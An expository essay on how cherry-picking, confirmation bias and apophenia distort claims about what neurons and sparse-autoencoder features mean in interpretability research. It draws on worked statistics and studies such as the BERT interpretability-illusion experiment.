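# Cherry-picking and confirmation bias in claims about what neurons mean

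## How a neuron gets its label, and where bias can enter

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output by computing many thousands of intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. They commonly write a short description of one part of the network, for example that a neuron responds to dogs or to legal language, and often base it on the ten or twenty inputs that activate the neuron most. Two biases can spoil the description: cherry-picking, where the researcher shows that neuron because its inputs look tidy, and confirmation bias, where the researcher sees a pattern in the inputs because they already had one in mind.

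### Units, activations and exemplars

A neuron is a small calculation. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through an example in which a neuron receives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the layer before it. The neuron multiplies these numbers by its own weights (0.34, −0.02 and 1.01) and adds the results to get 0.666. It then replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. Another neuron in the same toy layer has weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its sum is about −3 and its output is zero. A neuron's output for a given input is called its activation. Activations change with the input, but the weights stay fixed after training.

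*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for anything in a network that gives one number per input. Units include neurons, channels in image networks, and directions, which are weighted sums of many neurons.

Researchers usually find out what a unit responds to by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability methods, describes searching a dataset for those inputs as perhaps the simplest approach. The researcher runs every input in the dataset through the network, records the unit's activation on each, and keeps the k inputs with the highest activations, called the unit's top-activating exemplars. Usually k is between ten and twenty; *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), a recent labelling method for image networks, uses 20. In a language model, the activation belongs to a token (a word or a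 piece of one), and the exemplar is that token with some of the text around it. Someone then reads the exemplars and writes a description of what they have in common, which becomes the unit's label.

With a million inputs and k set to 20, the exemplars make up one in every 50,000 inputs, and all come from the same end of the list.

### Units that respond to several unrelated things

Many neurons have no single theme and are called "polysemantic". *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One suspected cause is that a network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each one with a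 combination of neurons.

A list of a neuron's top exemplars can hide some of what the neuron responds to. Bricken and colleagues searched the top 20 exemplars of each of the 512 neurons in their language model's middle layer for Arabic script, and found only one example, in one neuron's list. Yet the layer did carry information about Arabic. The neuron whose activity best tracked Arabic responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic was too small a part of that mixture to show at the top of the list.

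Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get units with one theme each. An SAE is a second, small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of "features", with a penalty that keeps most features at zero on any given input. The layer's activations x are approximately b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where each dᵢ is a direction, fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i is active, and b is a constant. Bricken and colleagues turned their 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely. Since fᵢ(x) is one number per input, an SAE feature is a unit like any other. Nothing in the training refers to words or concepts, so features start without names and also get their labels from exemplars.

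### From a sorted list to a published label

In an invented example, a researcher has an SAE with 16,384 features for a small language model, and runs a million snippets from local newspapers through it. She opens sixty features. About twenty have exemplars with an obvious theme, so she labels those and puts four in the main figure of her paper. One of the four, unit 1,407, has twenty exemplars. Eleven report prison sentences ("jailed for six years"), five report sporting bans ("banned for eight weeks") and two report driving bans. The other two describe a man who queued for four hours outside a town hall and a stew that simmers for forty minutes. She labels the unit "punishment". The figure has room for six exemplars, so she prints the top six, which are all prison sentences.

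Nothing in this story is careless by ordinary standards, and her judgement has still entered at three points.

**Which units she inspected and showed.** The figure shows four units. It omits the forty that made no sense to her and the 16,324 that she never opened. Real studies work at about this scale. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts typical SAEs at 16,384 to 262,144 features and manual inspection at around a hundred, between 0.6% and 0.04% of the total. A selection rule can also be part of the method. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* scores each neuron by dividing the 99th percentile of its activations by the median, and uses the score to separate neurons with consistent responses from those with scattered ones. This is sensible, but a success rate for the neurons above such a threshold would not apply to the whole layer.

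**Which inputs she displayed.** The inputs she could display depended on her dataset. In a local newspaper, a length of time after the word "for" is often a jail term or a ban. If she had used cookery blogs, she might have labelled the same unit "cooking times". *Toward Transparent AI* lists the diversity of a dataset's examples as a general limit on any method that relies on the dataset.

The choice of activation cut-off can also introduce bias. Bricken and colleagues measured its effect for one of their clearest features, which responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, so the label is a good one. But that share is 98% when the feature is strongly active and 25% when it is barely active. Anyone who looked only at the top exemplars would miss that most of the weakest activations are on tokens that aren't Arabic.

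The label "punishment" fits eighteen of the twenty exemplars. "A length of time after 'for'" fits all twenty, including the queue and stew exemplars that the researcher took for noise, and so does "English prose." The exemplars can't show which label is right, because they include no input on which the neuron did not activate.

Oikarinen and colleagues show the same problem with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary "pet" neuron is active only on the dogs and the cat. They score four candidate labels in three ways.

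| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap (pictures in both groups, divided by pictures in either) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Checking a label against the exemplars gives only the first column of numbers, where "animal" scores as well as "pet". Broadening a label can never lower its score on that measure. Oikarinen and colleagues note that showing raters the top inputs and asking whether the label fits is perhaps the most common way to evaluate a label.

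Most SAE work now uses a language model to interpret the examples, which shifts this judgement to the model but doesn't remove it. Kim and colleagues have a category for labels that capture a topic but omit a surface pattern the examples share. If unit 1,407 really tracks "for" followed by a length of time, the label "punishment" belongs in that category.

The errors can also reinforce each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes a loop for SAEs in which the choice of dataset biases the features, people over-interpret the features, weak validation lets strong claims through, and those claims influence the next dataset.

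### Three claims that one figure can support

If the researcher publishes her figure with its four units, readers could take it to support at least three claims, each of which would need quite different evidence.

The narrowest claim is that unit 1,407 responds to punishment. To support it, the researcher needs to test the unit on inputs that nobody used to write the label, including some where "punishment" and rival labels predict different responses. For example, "fined £200" describes a punishment but no length of time, while "stayed for two weeks" describes a length of time but no punishment. Bricken and colleagues require that the theme usually be present when the feature is active, and that the feature usually be active when the theme is present. For Arabic script, they had an independent measure of the theme, and its correlation with the feature's activity was 0.74 over 40 million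 tokens.

Even a label that passes describes only which inputs activate the unit. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a network can represent information without using it. If "this unit means punishment" is also meant to describe the unit's effect on the output, the researcher has to change the activation and check whether the output changes as the label predicts.

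More handpicked features would not support the much wider claim that most of the 16,384 features have meanings of this kind, however convincing each example is. To support that claim, she needs a random sample from the full list of features, a standard for "interpretable" that she wrote down before looking, and a count of the features that fail it.

The broadest claim is that SAEs, as a method, find meanings that the network has learned. Testing this claim requires a null comparison, which means running the same procedure on something that lacks the property in question. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its features get labels that score just as well, the scores cannot be evidence of learned meanings. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports this problem with the scores that language models give to labels.

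A sentence can easily leave unclear which claim it makes. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) quotes an example from Anthropic's work: "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models." This could mean that some features are interpretable, that most are, or that more are than in a random network. Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce the main results on Llama 3.1, an openly available model, and succeeded with the basic ones. They concluded that the approach gives compelling demonstrations in selected cases but often falls short of systematic reliability, and the quoted sentence is compatible with both findings.

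An existence claim is that at least one unit of a given kind exists, while a prevalence claim is that a certain share of units are of that kind. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, draws much the same distinction in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*. He asks for randomly selected examples as context for any qualitative evidence, except for existence proofs, where he considers one example enough if the result is trustworthy.

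An existence claim does not require a random sample, but the chosen unit must pass a test on fresh inputs, which matters especially after a long search. Suppose chance alone gives one unit in a thousand a convincing list of exemplars (the figure is made up). Among 16,384 units, about sixteen would then have convincing lists by chance, and a researcher who looks for the cleanest units is likely to find some of them.

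Bricken and colleagues call their detailed study of a few features an "existence proof". In another part of the paper, they use different evidence to argue that the typical feature is interpretable.

### Cherry-picking, confirmation bias and apophenia

Cherry-picking units means showing some because they look clean, without saying how many one examined. Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking or weighing evidence so that it favours a label one already has in mind. The researcher who dismisses the queue and the stew as noise is doing this. Confirmation bias can also enter more subtly, when some units get more scrutiny than others. Bricken and colleagues mention that some features made no sense at first and became clear on deeper inspection. They may well have been right each time, but anyone who takes a second look only at the unclear units can turn failures into successes without ever finding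 that an apparent success was a failure.

Apophenia is seeing a meaningful pattern in items whose similarities are due to chance. Unlike confirmation bias, it does not require a prior belief in a particular label. But it can lead to confirmation bias within seconds if the chance pattern suggests a label, which then affects how the person interprets the remaining exemplars.

None of these words implies dishonesty. Nanda says that researchers produce misleading evidence "accidentally or purposefully", and it is easy to see how it could happen by accident, since clean units are the easiest to explain in a figure. Bricken and colleagues say that the features in their detailed study are "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze", and they published the rest for anyone to browse, so the selection is unlikely to mislead readers who know this. Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticise bad habits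 across the field in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) and count themselves among the offenders.

Cherry-picking is also hard to detect from the finished figure. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied a related problem in explanations that tell a person what would have had to be different for a model to decide otherwise, such as a higher income on a loan application. Many such explanations can be valid at once, and Hinns and colleagues call one cherry-picked if it is not the top choice under the provider's real ranking rule. They found that an outside auditor mostly could not detect cherry-picking, even with full access to the procedure, because valid explanations often varied by more than the effect of the picking. They recommend fixing the procedure in advance over trying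 to detect cherry-picking afterwards. Their experiments did not involve neurons, but a reader who sees four clean units and no account of the other 16,380 is in no better position to detect it than that auditor.

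## How choosing which units to show distorts the picture

A unit is clean if its exemplars all seem to fit a single simple label. A figure full of clean units can look the same whether such units are common or rare. Suppose that 5% of a layer's 2,000 units, or 100, are clean. A researcher with room for twelve units per figure could fill eight figures with different clean units, and a reader who saw all eight would learn nothing about the other 1,900 units.

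If a researcher keeps inspecting units in a 2,000-unit layer until she has twelve clean ones for a figure, she is certain to find them whether 5% or 90% of the layer is clean. The figure is therefore no evidence for one share over the other. It shows only that at least 12 of the 2,000 units, or 0.6%, are clean.

If she had drawn her twelve units at random from a layer where 90% of units were clean, all twelve would be clean about 28% of the time (0.9¹²). If only 5% were clean, all twelve would be clean about twice in 10¹⁶ draws, and more than half of draws would contain no clean unit. The same twelve pictures can therefore be close to conclusive evidence about the layer or worthless, depending on how she chose the units.

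If 5% of the units are clean, she would have to open about 240 to find her twelve. At a minute each, that takes four hours, so she can easily make an impressive figure from a layer in which 95% of the units are unclear. If she reports that she opened 240 units in random order and found twelve clean ones, readers can calculate the 5%. Without the total, the figure shows only that clean units exist, not how common they are.

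### Why the best-scoring units do worse when measured again

Researchers can also score every unit and show the highest-scoring ones. The score might be the share of raters who agree with a label, or a measure of how well the label predicts the unit's activations. This can still distort the picture, though it seems more objective than picking by eye, because a score depends partly on the unit and partly on luck, such as which inputs happened to be in the test.

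Suppose a researcher measures each of 1,000 units once and keeps the ten with the highest scores. Each unit has a true score, which is the average it would get over endless repeated measurements. The true scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Each measurement adds noise, also with a standard deviation of 0.10.

The measured scores are more spread out than the true ones because they contain both kinds of variation. Their standard deviation is √(0.10² + 0.10²), or about 0.141. The top 1% of a bell curve lies on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the ten highest measured scores average about 0.30 + 2.67 × 0.141 = 0.68.

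She then measures the ten again on fresh inputs. If a unit's first score was s and the mean of all units is m, its expected second score is

m + r(s − m), where r = (variance of true scores) / (variance of true scores + variance of noise).

Here r is 0.01/0.02, or one half, so the ten units average about 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.49. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The units have not changed, but they ranked at the top partly because they are good and partly by chance, and the chance part doesn't carry over to a new measurement.

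The selection did achieve something, since 0.49 is well above 0.30. But half of the apparent advantage was luck, and a paper that printed 0.68 would be reporting it as a property of the units. How much a score drops depends on how noisy it is:

| Spread of true scores | Noise in each measurement | Average of the top 1% when selected | Average when measured again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
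| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

When the score is noisier, the selected units look better but are actually worse. In the last row, the top ten score almost twice the average even though every unit is equally good.

Scoring the ten units again on the same inputs with the same raters would not reveal the problem, because much of the same luck would affect the new scores. The second measurement needs inputs that were not used to select the units. The argument also applies to units that a researcher picks by eye, because judging that a list looks clean is also a measurement, and probably a noisy one.

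### How early papers chose the units in their figures

One of the earliest well-known figures of this kind used a random sample. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied an image classifier they had trained on 1.3 million photographs. For layers 2 to 5, they took "a random subset of feature maps", where a feature map is the set of one channel's activations at every position in an image. For each map, they showed the photographs that produced the nine strongest activations, each beside a reconstruction of the patterns in it that had caused the activation.

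Zeiler and Fergus single out some maps in the text, including ones for dog faces, birds' legs and keyboards. These appear in a grid alongside randomly chosen maps, so readers can compare them with the others. Zeiler and Fergus describe "strong grouping" within each map but do not count how many maps fit a theme. Counting would have required some difficult judgements. For example, the photographs in one layer-5 map seem to have little in common, but Zeiler and Fergus conclude from the reconstructions that the map responds to grass in the background. They may be right, but whether that map fits a theme depends on how obvious the shared feature has to be.

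Choosing units at random also doesn't change who interprets them. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey, lists subjective interpretation as a major limitation of visualisation methods, since the people who invented a method typically interpret its results by visual inspection.

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. Some were LSTMs, which have memory cells that can hold a value over many steps. The paper shows "several examples of cells with interpretable activations". One cell starts each line at a high value and decays until the next line break, so it works as a counter of line length. Others switch on inside quotation marks or comments, or grow stronger as code becomes more deeply indented.

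The running text doesn't give the number of cells that Karpathy and colleagues examined, and a one-layer LSTM of their largest size had 512. But their claim was that such cells exist. They explain that an LSTM can in principle track whether it is inside a quotation, but that training might never find that solution. A single cell is enough to answer this doubt, and they found one that kept track of quotations for about 230 characters, although the training signal could not directly reach back more than 100. *LSTMVis* (2016), which presents a tool for exploring these networks, describes the result with suitable care, saying that "selected cells" can model clear events such as an opening parenthesis.

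*Feature Visualization* (2017) is a harder case because it includes both a handpicked set of pictures and a complete one. Its method starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to raise a chosen unit's activation, which produces a synthetic picture of what the unit responds to. The article opens with a selection of striking pictures from GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1. The caption mentions an appendix with pictures for all channels, so readers can compare the selection with the full set. The main text also includes a unit with no single clear meaning, which responds to a mixture of cats, foxes and cars.

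The same article reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than individual neurons do. The accompanying figure shows several random directions that look meaningful, described in the caption as "hand-picked for interpretability". Because they were hand-picked, the figure can't show how often random directions look meaningful. The article bases its claim about frequency on its authors' experience and on two earlier studies that had reached different conclusions.

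Three years later, in *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made a much bolder claim about the same network. They offer "a couple examples we think are illustrative", among them neurons that detect curves and a neuron that detects dog heads at any angle. They also write that thousands of hours of study have led them to believe that "the typical case" is an understandable neuron, but they don't support this claim about prevalence with a count.

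Two features of the claim make it hard to test. Olah and colleagues say that many neurons are mysterious at first but usually turn out to have a simple explanation, so the success rate depends on how long one keeps trying. They also allow that sometimes another direction is understandable rather than a neuron. A layer has infinitely many directions, so a researcher who can't make sense of a neuron can always search for a nearby direction that makes sense. They do warn that the essay may give an "overly rosy picture", and go on to describe polysemantic neurons.

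*Zoom In* opened a series of articles that Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) collected in *Thread*. The group went through all 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers and sorted them into families. Some neurons got only a few minutes of attention, and some did not fit neatly into any family, but the survey comes much closer than most work of the period to accounting for all the neurons from which examples are drawn. The group started with these layers partly because they are easier to study, being close to the input and having relatively few neurons. Choosing layers for their clarity can distort the picture even when every neuron in them is examined, so the result does not carry over to the deeper layers.

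### The case against showing the best cases

*Toward Transparent AI* calls cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive" in interpretability research. One harm it describes is that people overestimate a method when they see only its successes. The survey cites several studies in which a method worked well on only a fraction of the examples.

The other harm builds up over time, as researchers develop the methods that look best. Suppose method A gives a perfect label to 5% of units and nonsense to the rest, while method B gives a decent label to 60%. If each paper prints its twelve best units, A will look better and attract more follow-up work, although B explains far more of the network. The survey warns that some computations are naturally easier for people to understand than others, so the field may end up with tools that work only on the simple ones. It recommends testing methods on tasks drawn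 at random or picked to make the method fail, and stating openly when a method works only in limited cases.

Stephen Casper, one of the survey's authors, has applied this criticism to *Feature Visualization*. He compared the article's opening pictures with random ones from a deep layer of another network, Inception-v4. He took the random pictures from OpenAI Microscope, a website with visualisations of the units in several image networks. He found them much less clear and, having worked with such pictures a lot, judged them quite typical.

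I would expect most people who browse the site to agree with him, but the comparison is weaker than it looks.

The two sets of pictures come from different networks, and the random ones all come from a deep layer, where units are harder to describe, so some of the gap may come from the network and the depth rather than the selection. A fairer test would draw channels at random from each layer in the article's own appendix and have people rate them alongside the opening pictures without knowing which were which.

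Casper also objects that *Zoom In* presents a few circuits that seem to make sense but does not correct for the number of hypotheses its authors could have tried. A circuit is a small group of connected units that together compute something, and a network contains an enormous number of possible circuits. Even 1,056 neurons make 557,040 pairs, although most of those pairs have no direct connection.

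As with units, the more candidate circuits a researcher tries, the more will look convincing by chance. The simplest correction divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of tests, so with 200 candidates, each must pass at 0.025%. But this requires knowing how many candidates there were, and someone who browses a network for months is unlikely to have kept count. It also requires a test with a known false-positive rate, and a researcher's impression that the weights look meaningful has no such rate. In practice, it is easier to treat the circuit as a hypothesis and test it with evidence that did not influence the choice.

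### What the examples are good for

Defenders of these papers can reasonably reply that an existence claim needs only one case, as with the cell that tracked quotations for 230 characters. Exploration also needs examples, because nobody can measure how common curve detectors are before somebody has noticed one. Casper accepts much of this. He grants that vivid examples help readers build an intuition quickly, and admits to putting the rosiest ones in the first figure of his own papers. But he objects to papers that make such examples their main argument.

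Olah and colleagues acknowledge some anxiety among interpretability researchers that their work is too qualitative to be taken seriously, and reply that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result too. This is a fair defence of reporting what one observes, but not of claims about what is typical. Their own essay begins with a counterexample. Theodor Schwann made three general claims about cells in 1839, and while two are still familiar, the third, about how cells form, "turned out to be horribly wrong".

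The strongest reply is the work on curve detectors, for which Olah and colleagues give seven lines of evidence:

- Images optimised to activate the neurons contain curves.
- The photographs that activate them strongly contain curves at the expected angle, and those that activate them moderately tend to contain less perfect ones.
- The neurons respond to artificial curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
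- When someone gradually rotates a photograph, one detector stops responding and the detector for the next angle takes over.
- The weights leading into the neurons amount to a recognisable method for detecting curves.
- Later neurons that use the detectors respond to things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
- When the researchers set the weights by hand according to their theory, the artificial detectors behaved much like the originals.

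They concede that this does not fully rule out that the neurons also respond to some rare second kind of input. Casper thinks the curve-detector research is thorough enough to leave little room for doubt, but he still objects that detecting curves is a very simple task. The researchers chose these neurons for their clarity, but this matters little because most of the seven tests could still have failed afterward.

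The tests could not show what else was in the layer. Olah and colleagues described the curve detectors as a family that together covers the full range of angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the same network and found curve detectors missing from the family of neurons. This finding does not contradict the earlier descriptions of individual neurons, but it shows that careful study of those neurons had not produced a complete list of curve detectors, even in one of the most closely studied parts of any network.

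### Three assumptions about single units

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that pictures of single units encourage people to assume, without checking, that the picture is representative of the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a clearly defined part of what the network does, and that the neuron is representative of the network.

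Choosing clean units most directly undermines the assumption that the neuron is typical of the network. A random sample like that of Zeiler and Fergus helps with this but not with the other two assumptions, since a researcher can still misread a randomly chosen neuron's picture or overrate its importance.

Leavitt and Morcos borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher, to show how a picture can misrepresent a neuron. In the example, a hypothetical neuron responds to random noise, meaning images that look like television static. A method that generates the neuron's "optimal" input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images the neuron responds to most strongly.

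To assess how important selective neurons are, they review experiments on class selectivity, which measures how much a neuron's response varies between classes of input, such as different kinds of object. If selective neurons contributed most to a network's performance, networks with more of them should perform better on new data. Morcos and colleagues had found no such relationship, or even the reverse. Other researchers deleted neurons and got mixed results. One group deleted several neurons at once, and its results suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial. Another found that in language models, deleting neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than deleting less selective ones.

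Deleting a neuron is a limited test because the network has already learned to rely on it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, so that few selective neurons could develop. This did little harm to the networks' performance, and some performed better.

If this holds more widely, a researcher who picks the cleanest neurons is not picking the ones that matter most. But class selectivity is a narrow measure of how clean a neuron is. Curves appear in photographs of almost everything, so a curve detector could have low class selectivity and still be clean and useful. The experiments therefore don't show that clean neurons are unimportant, but they do give a reason to test whether a particular one matters.

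Leavitt and Morcos also give existence claims less weight than the defenders do. They write that proving something exists rarely tells us much about whether it is relevant to how the network functions, unless there was strong evidence beforehand that it didn't exist. A fifth or sixth example of a neuron that responds to dogs does not meet that condition. The memory cells of Karpathy and colleagues come close, because there was at least a serious argument that training would not produce them.

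Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to be more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it feels, and to show where an example lies in the distribution of the property it is meant to illustrate. In a figure of twelve units, researchers could simply print each unit's rank beside it. Readers who see "3rd of 2,000" will know that the unit is not typical.

Leavitt and Morcos point out that the habit of describing a network through its selective neurons came from neuroscience. Several of the tests that Olah and colleagues used on curve detectors came from there too. Neuroscientists also face a selection problem. An electrode picks up only the cells near its tip, and an experimenter looking for responses may well move on from a silent cell. Neuroscientists often can't list the cells they missed. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit on every input, so there is always a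 full list of units to draw from.

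## Why a list of ten examples so often seems to have a theme

A researcher who draws units at random can't favour those that look easy to interpret, but she still has to read each unit's exemplars and decide whether they have something in common. People very easily conclude that they do. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) measured this tendency in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They had set out to find meaningful neurons in a language model, and their pilot experiments seemed to find many.

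### Three themes for neuron 221

BERT, a language model from 2018, turns a piece of text into numbers that other programs can use. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the base-sized version without further training. They represented each sentence by the 768 activations that the final layer computes for a marker at the start of the text, which is a common way to summarise a whole sentence. Each activation comes from one neuron, and together they give the sentence a position in a 768-dimensional space.

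The 624,712 sentences came from four collections: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other pieces of Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels.

Neuron 221 responded most strongly to Quora questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash, Tears for Fears and others. Anyone who saw only this list would probably label the neuron "song titles", or perhaps "questions about what a song means".

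In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with dates. One was about talks over a football stadium in 2006, another about an RAF pilot who rammed a German bomber in 1940, and a third about a newsletter from the manager of Queen in 2010. Both "historical events" and "sentences that begin with a date" would fit these examples.

In the novels, the characters took things out of other things: a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket, a walkie-talkie from a coat.

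The neuron and its weights were the same each time, and any of the three lists would have looked convincing in a figure. Bolukbasi and colleagues say neuron 221 is not special. After merging descriptions that meant the same thing, they counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections, whereas a neuron with one consistent meaning should have had only one.

The activations gave a partial warning. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations between every pair of collections, for every neuron, and the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other. "Top-activating" means only top among the inputs someone tried, and a list printed without its activations doesn't show how strongly those inputs activated the neuron.

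### How often people found a pattern

To see whether this was general, Bolukbasi and colleagues picked neurons at random and showed annotators the ten sentences that activated each one most. They mixed in lists of the top ten sentences for random directions, whose weights were chosen by chance, and lists of ten sentences drawn at random.

Two annotators judged each list, knowing which collection it came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. They looked for any property that at least three of the ten sentences shared, whether in subject, wording or form.

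| Ten sentences chosen as | Lists | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) | 5.05 |

The neurons showed clear patterns no more often than the random directions did. If Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotated only neurons, they could have correctly reported that 80% of a random sample had a clear pattern, and most readers would have taken this as evidence that BERT's neurons stand for things. The samples are small enough that the true rates could differ by twenty percentage points in either direction, but there is no sign that neurons are more likely than random directions to have a clear pattern.

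Both annotators found a pattern in only 14% of the lists of random sentences, so they weren't simply inventing everything. But at least one of them saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 lists, or 52%. Most researchers who label units work alone, so the rate for a single reader may be more useful. Across the 58 readings of these lists, two per list, the annotators found a pattern in 19, which means a single reader saw a theme in ten random sentences about 33% of the time.

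The two annotators also agreed very little about which random lists had patterns. If each had independently found patterns in a third of the 29 lists, both would have found a pattern in about three lists, and only one would have found a pattern in about thirteen. The actual numbers were four and eleven. This is too few lists to prove much, but seeing a pattern seems to have depended more on the reader than on the sentences. The four agreements are also weak evidence of a shared pattern, because a list counted as an agreement even if the annotators found different patterns in it.

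Some annotators saw patterns much more readily than others. One found 23 patterns in 40 lists, while another found 40 patterns in 25 lists, counting several in the same list. They read different lists, which may explain part of the gap. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute some of it to an "overactive" imagination.

The source of the sentences also mattered. When they came from novels, both annotators found a pattern in 5 of the 12 top-activating lists, neurons and random directions combined. For the other three collections, they both found one in 42 of 46. A researcher could therefore find patterns much more often by switching from novels to Wikipedia, without changing the network.

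### Finding a theme where there is none

The natural explanation for the themes people see in random lists is apophenia, which means seeing a meaningful pattern in chance similarities. Anyone who is free to pick the theme after reading the sentences will usually find one that fits.

Suppose a theme, such as "mentions a country", fits 10% of the sentences in a collection. The number of fitting sentences among ten random ones then follows a binomial distribution. The chance of getting three or more is

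1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ − 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.07.

A reader who hasn't named a theme beforehand would accept many different ones, such as sport, money, family, quoted speech or long sentences. Suppose there are 50 such themes, each fitting 10% of sentences and independent of the others. Any one theme has about a 7% chance of fitting at least three of the ten examples, so three matches would be mildly surprising if the reader had named that theme in advance. But the chance that at least one of the 50 themes reaches three matches is 1 − 0.93⁵⁰, or about 97%.

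A stricter standard helps a great deal:

| Matches required out of ten | Chance for one theme named in advance | Chance that any of 50 themes gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 97% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 8% |
| 7 | 0.0009% | 0.05% |

The figure of 50 is made up, and real themes overlap. A reader also doesn't go through a list of candidates. She notices that two sentences mention rivers and looks for a third. This still amounts to choosing among many candidates, because with a different pair of sentences she would have looked for something else.

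The patterns for BERT's neurons covered almost seven sentences on average. In the last row, chance rarely produces a theme that common, but only because the themes are narrow. If each of the 50 themes fits 30% of sentences instead of 10%, the chance that at least one of them covers seven or more of ten random sentences rises from 0.05% to about 41%.

The annotators' themes were often broad. They included "nature", "geography", "quoted speech" and, for Wikipedia, "direct statement of fact", which must fit much of the encyclopaedia. Broad themes would also explain why the patterns in random lists covered five sentences on average. With narrow themes, even an annotator who tried 50 of them would find a pattern that large in only 8% of lists.

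Knowing that seven of the ten exemplars fit a label means little until the reader knows how many of ten random sentences would fit. The reader can estimate this roughly by counting how many of a hundred random sentences from the same collection match the label.

### Real themes that come from the collection

Both annotators found patterns in the top-activating lists about six times as often as in random lists, so chance does not explain the difference. Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that the top-activating sentences had something in common largely because of how BERT arranges sentences in its 768-dimensional space and which sentences were in the dataset.

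The ten villages furthest in almost any compass direction within a country will have a real theme, because places at the edge of a country are often close together and places close together tend to be alike. The ten most northerly villages in Britain are all in Shetland, so they share a landscape, a history and a dependence on ferries. The ten most northerly in Italy are in the Alps and mostly German-speaking. Someone who saw only the British list might conclude that "north" means "island", and someone who saw only the Italian list might conclude that it means "German-speaking".

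BERT's space seems to work in much the same way. Each collection has its own region, and a classifier that could only draw flat boundaries through the space identified which collection a sentence came from with high accuracy. The Quora sentences farthest along a direction are therefore in a different region from the novel sentences farthest along it. Within each region, sentences with similar content lie close together.

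Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether this closeness explained the annotators' patterns. For each top sentence, they found its ten nearest neighbours in the whole space. They checked whether the top ten sentences were about as close to each other as to those neighbours, and turned the overlap into a "locality score". Lists with patterns averaged 0.026 and lists without averaged 0.010, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004).

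This supports their explanation, but the test is fairly indirect. When the four collections were tested separately, the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level in two of them. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron that encoded one concept in every collection could also have top sentences that lie close together. They point out that this can't be the explanation where a direction's theme changes from one collection to the next.

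They distinguish three ways in which a concept can be present in such a space:

- A global concept becomes more common as one moves in a certain direction, wherever one starts. On the map, cold is roughly like this as one travels north through Europe.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction too, but only within the region of one collection. Incomes rise as one goes north through Italy, and that rule is no use in Britain.
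- A local concept is a cluster with no direction at all. German-speaking villages lie near each other, but no compass bearing leads to more and more German from every starting point.

A label such as "neuron 221 encodes song titles" is a claim about a global concept. But a dataset-level or local concept could produce a top-ten list that looks the same.

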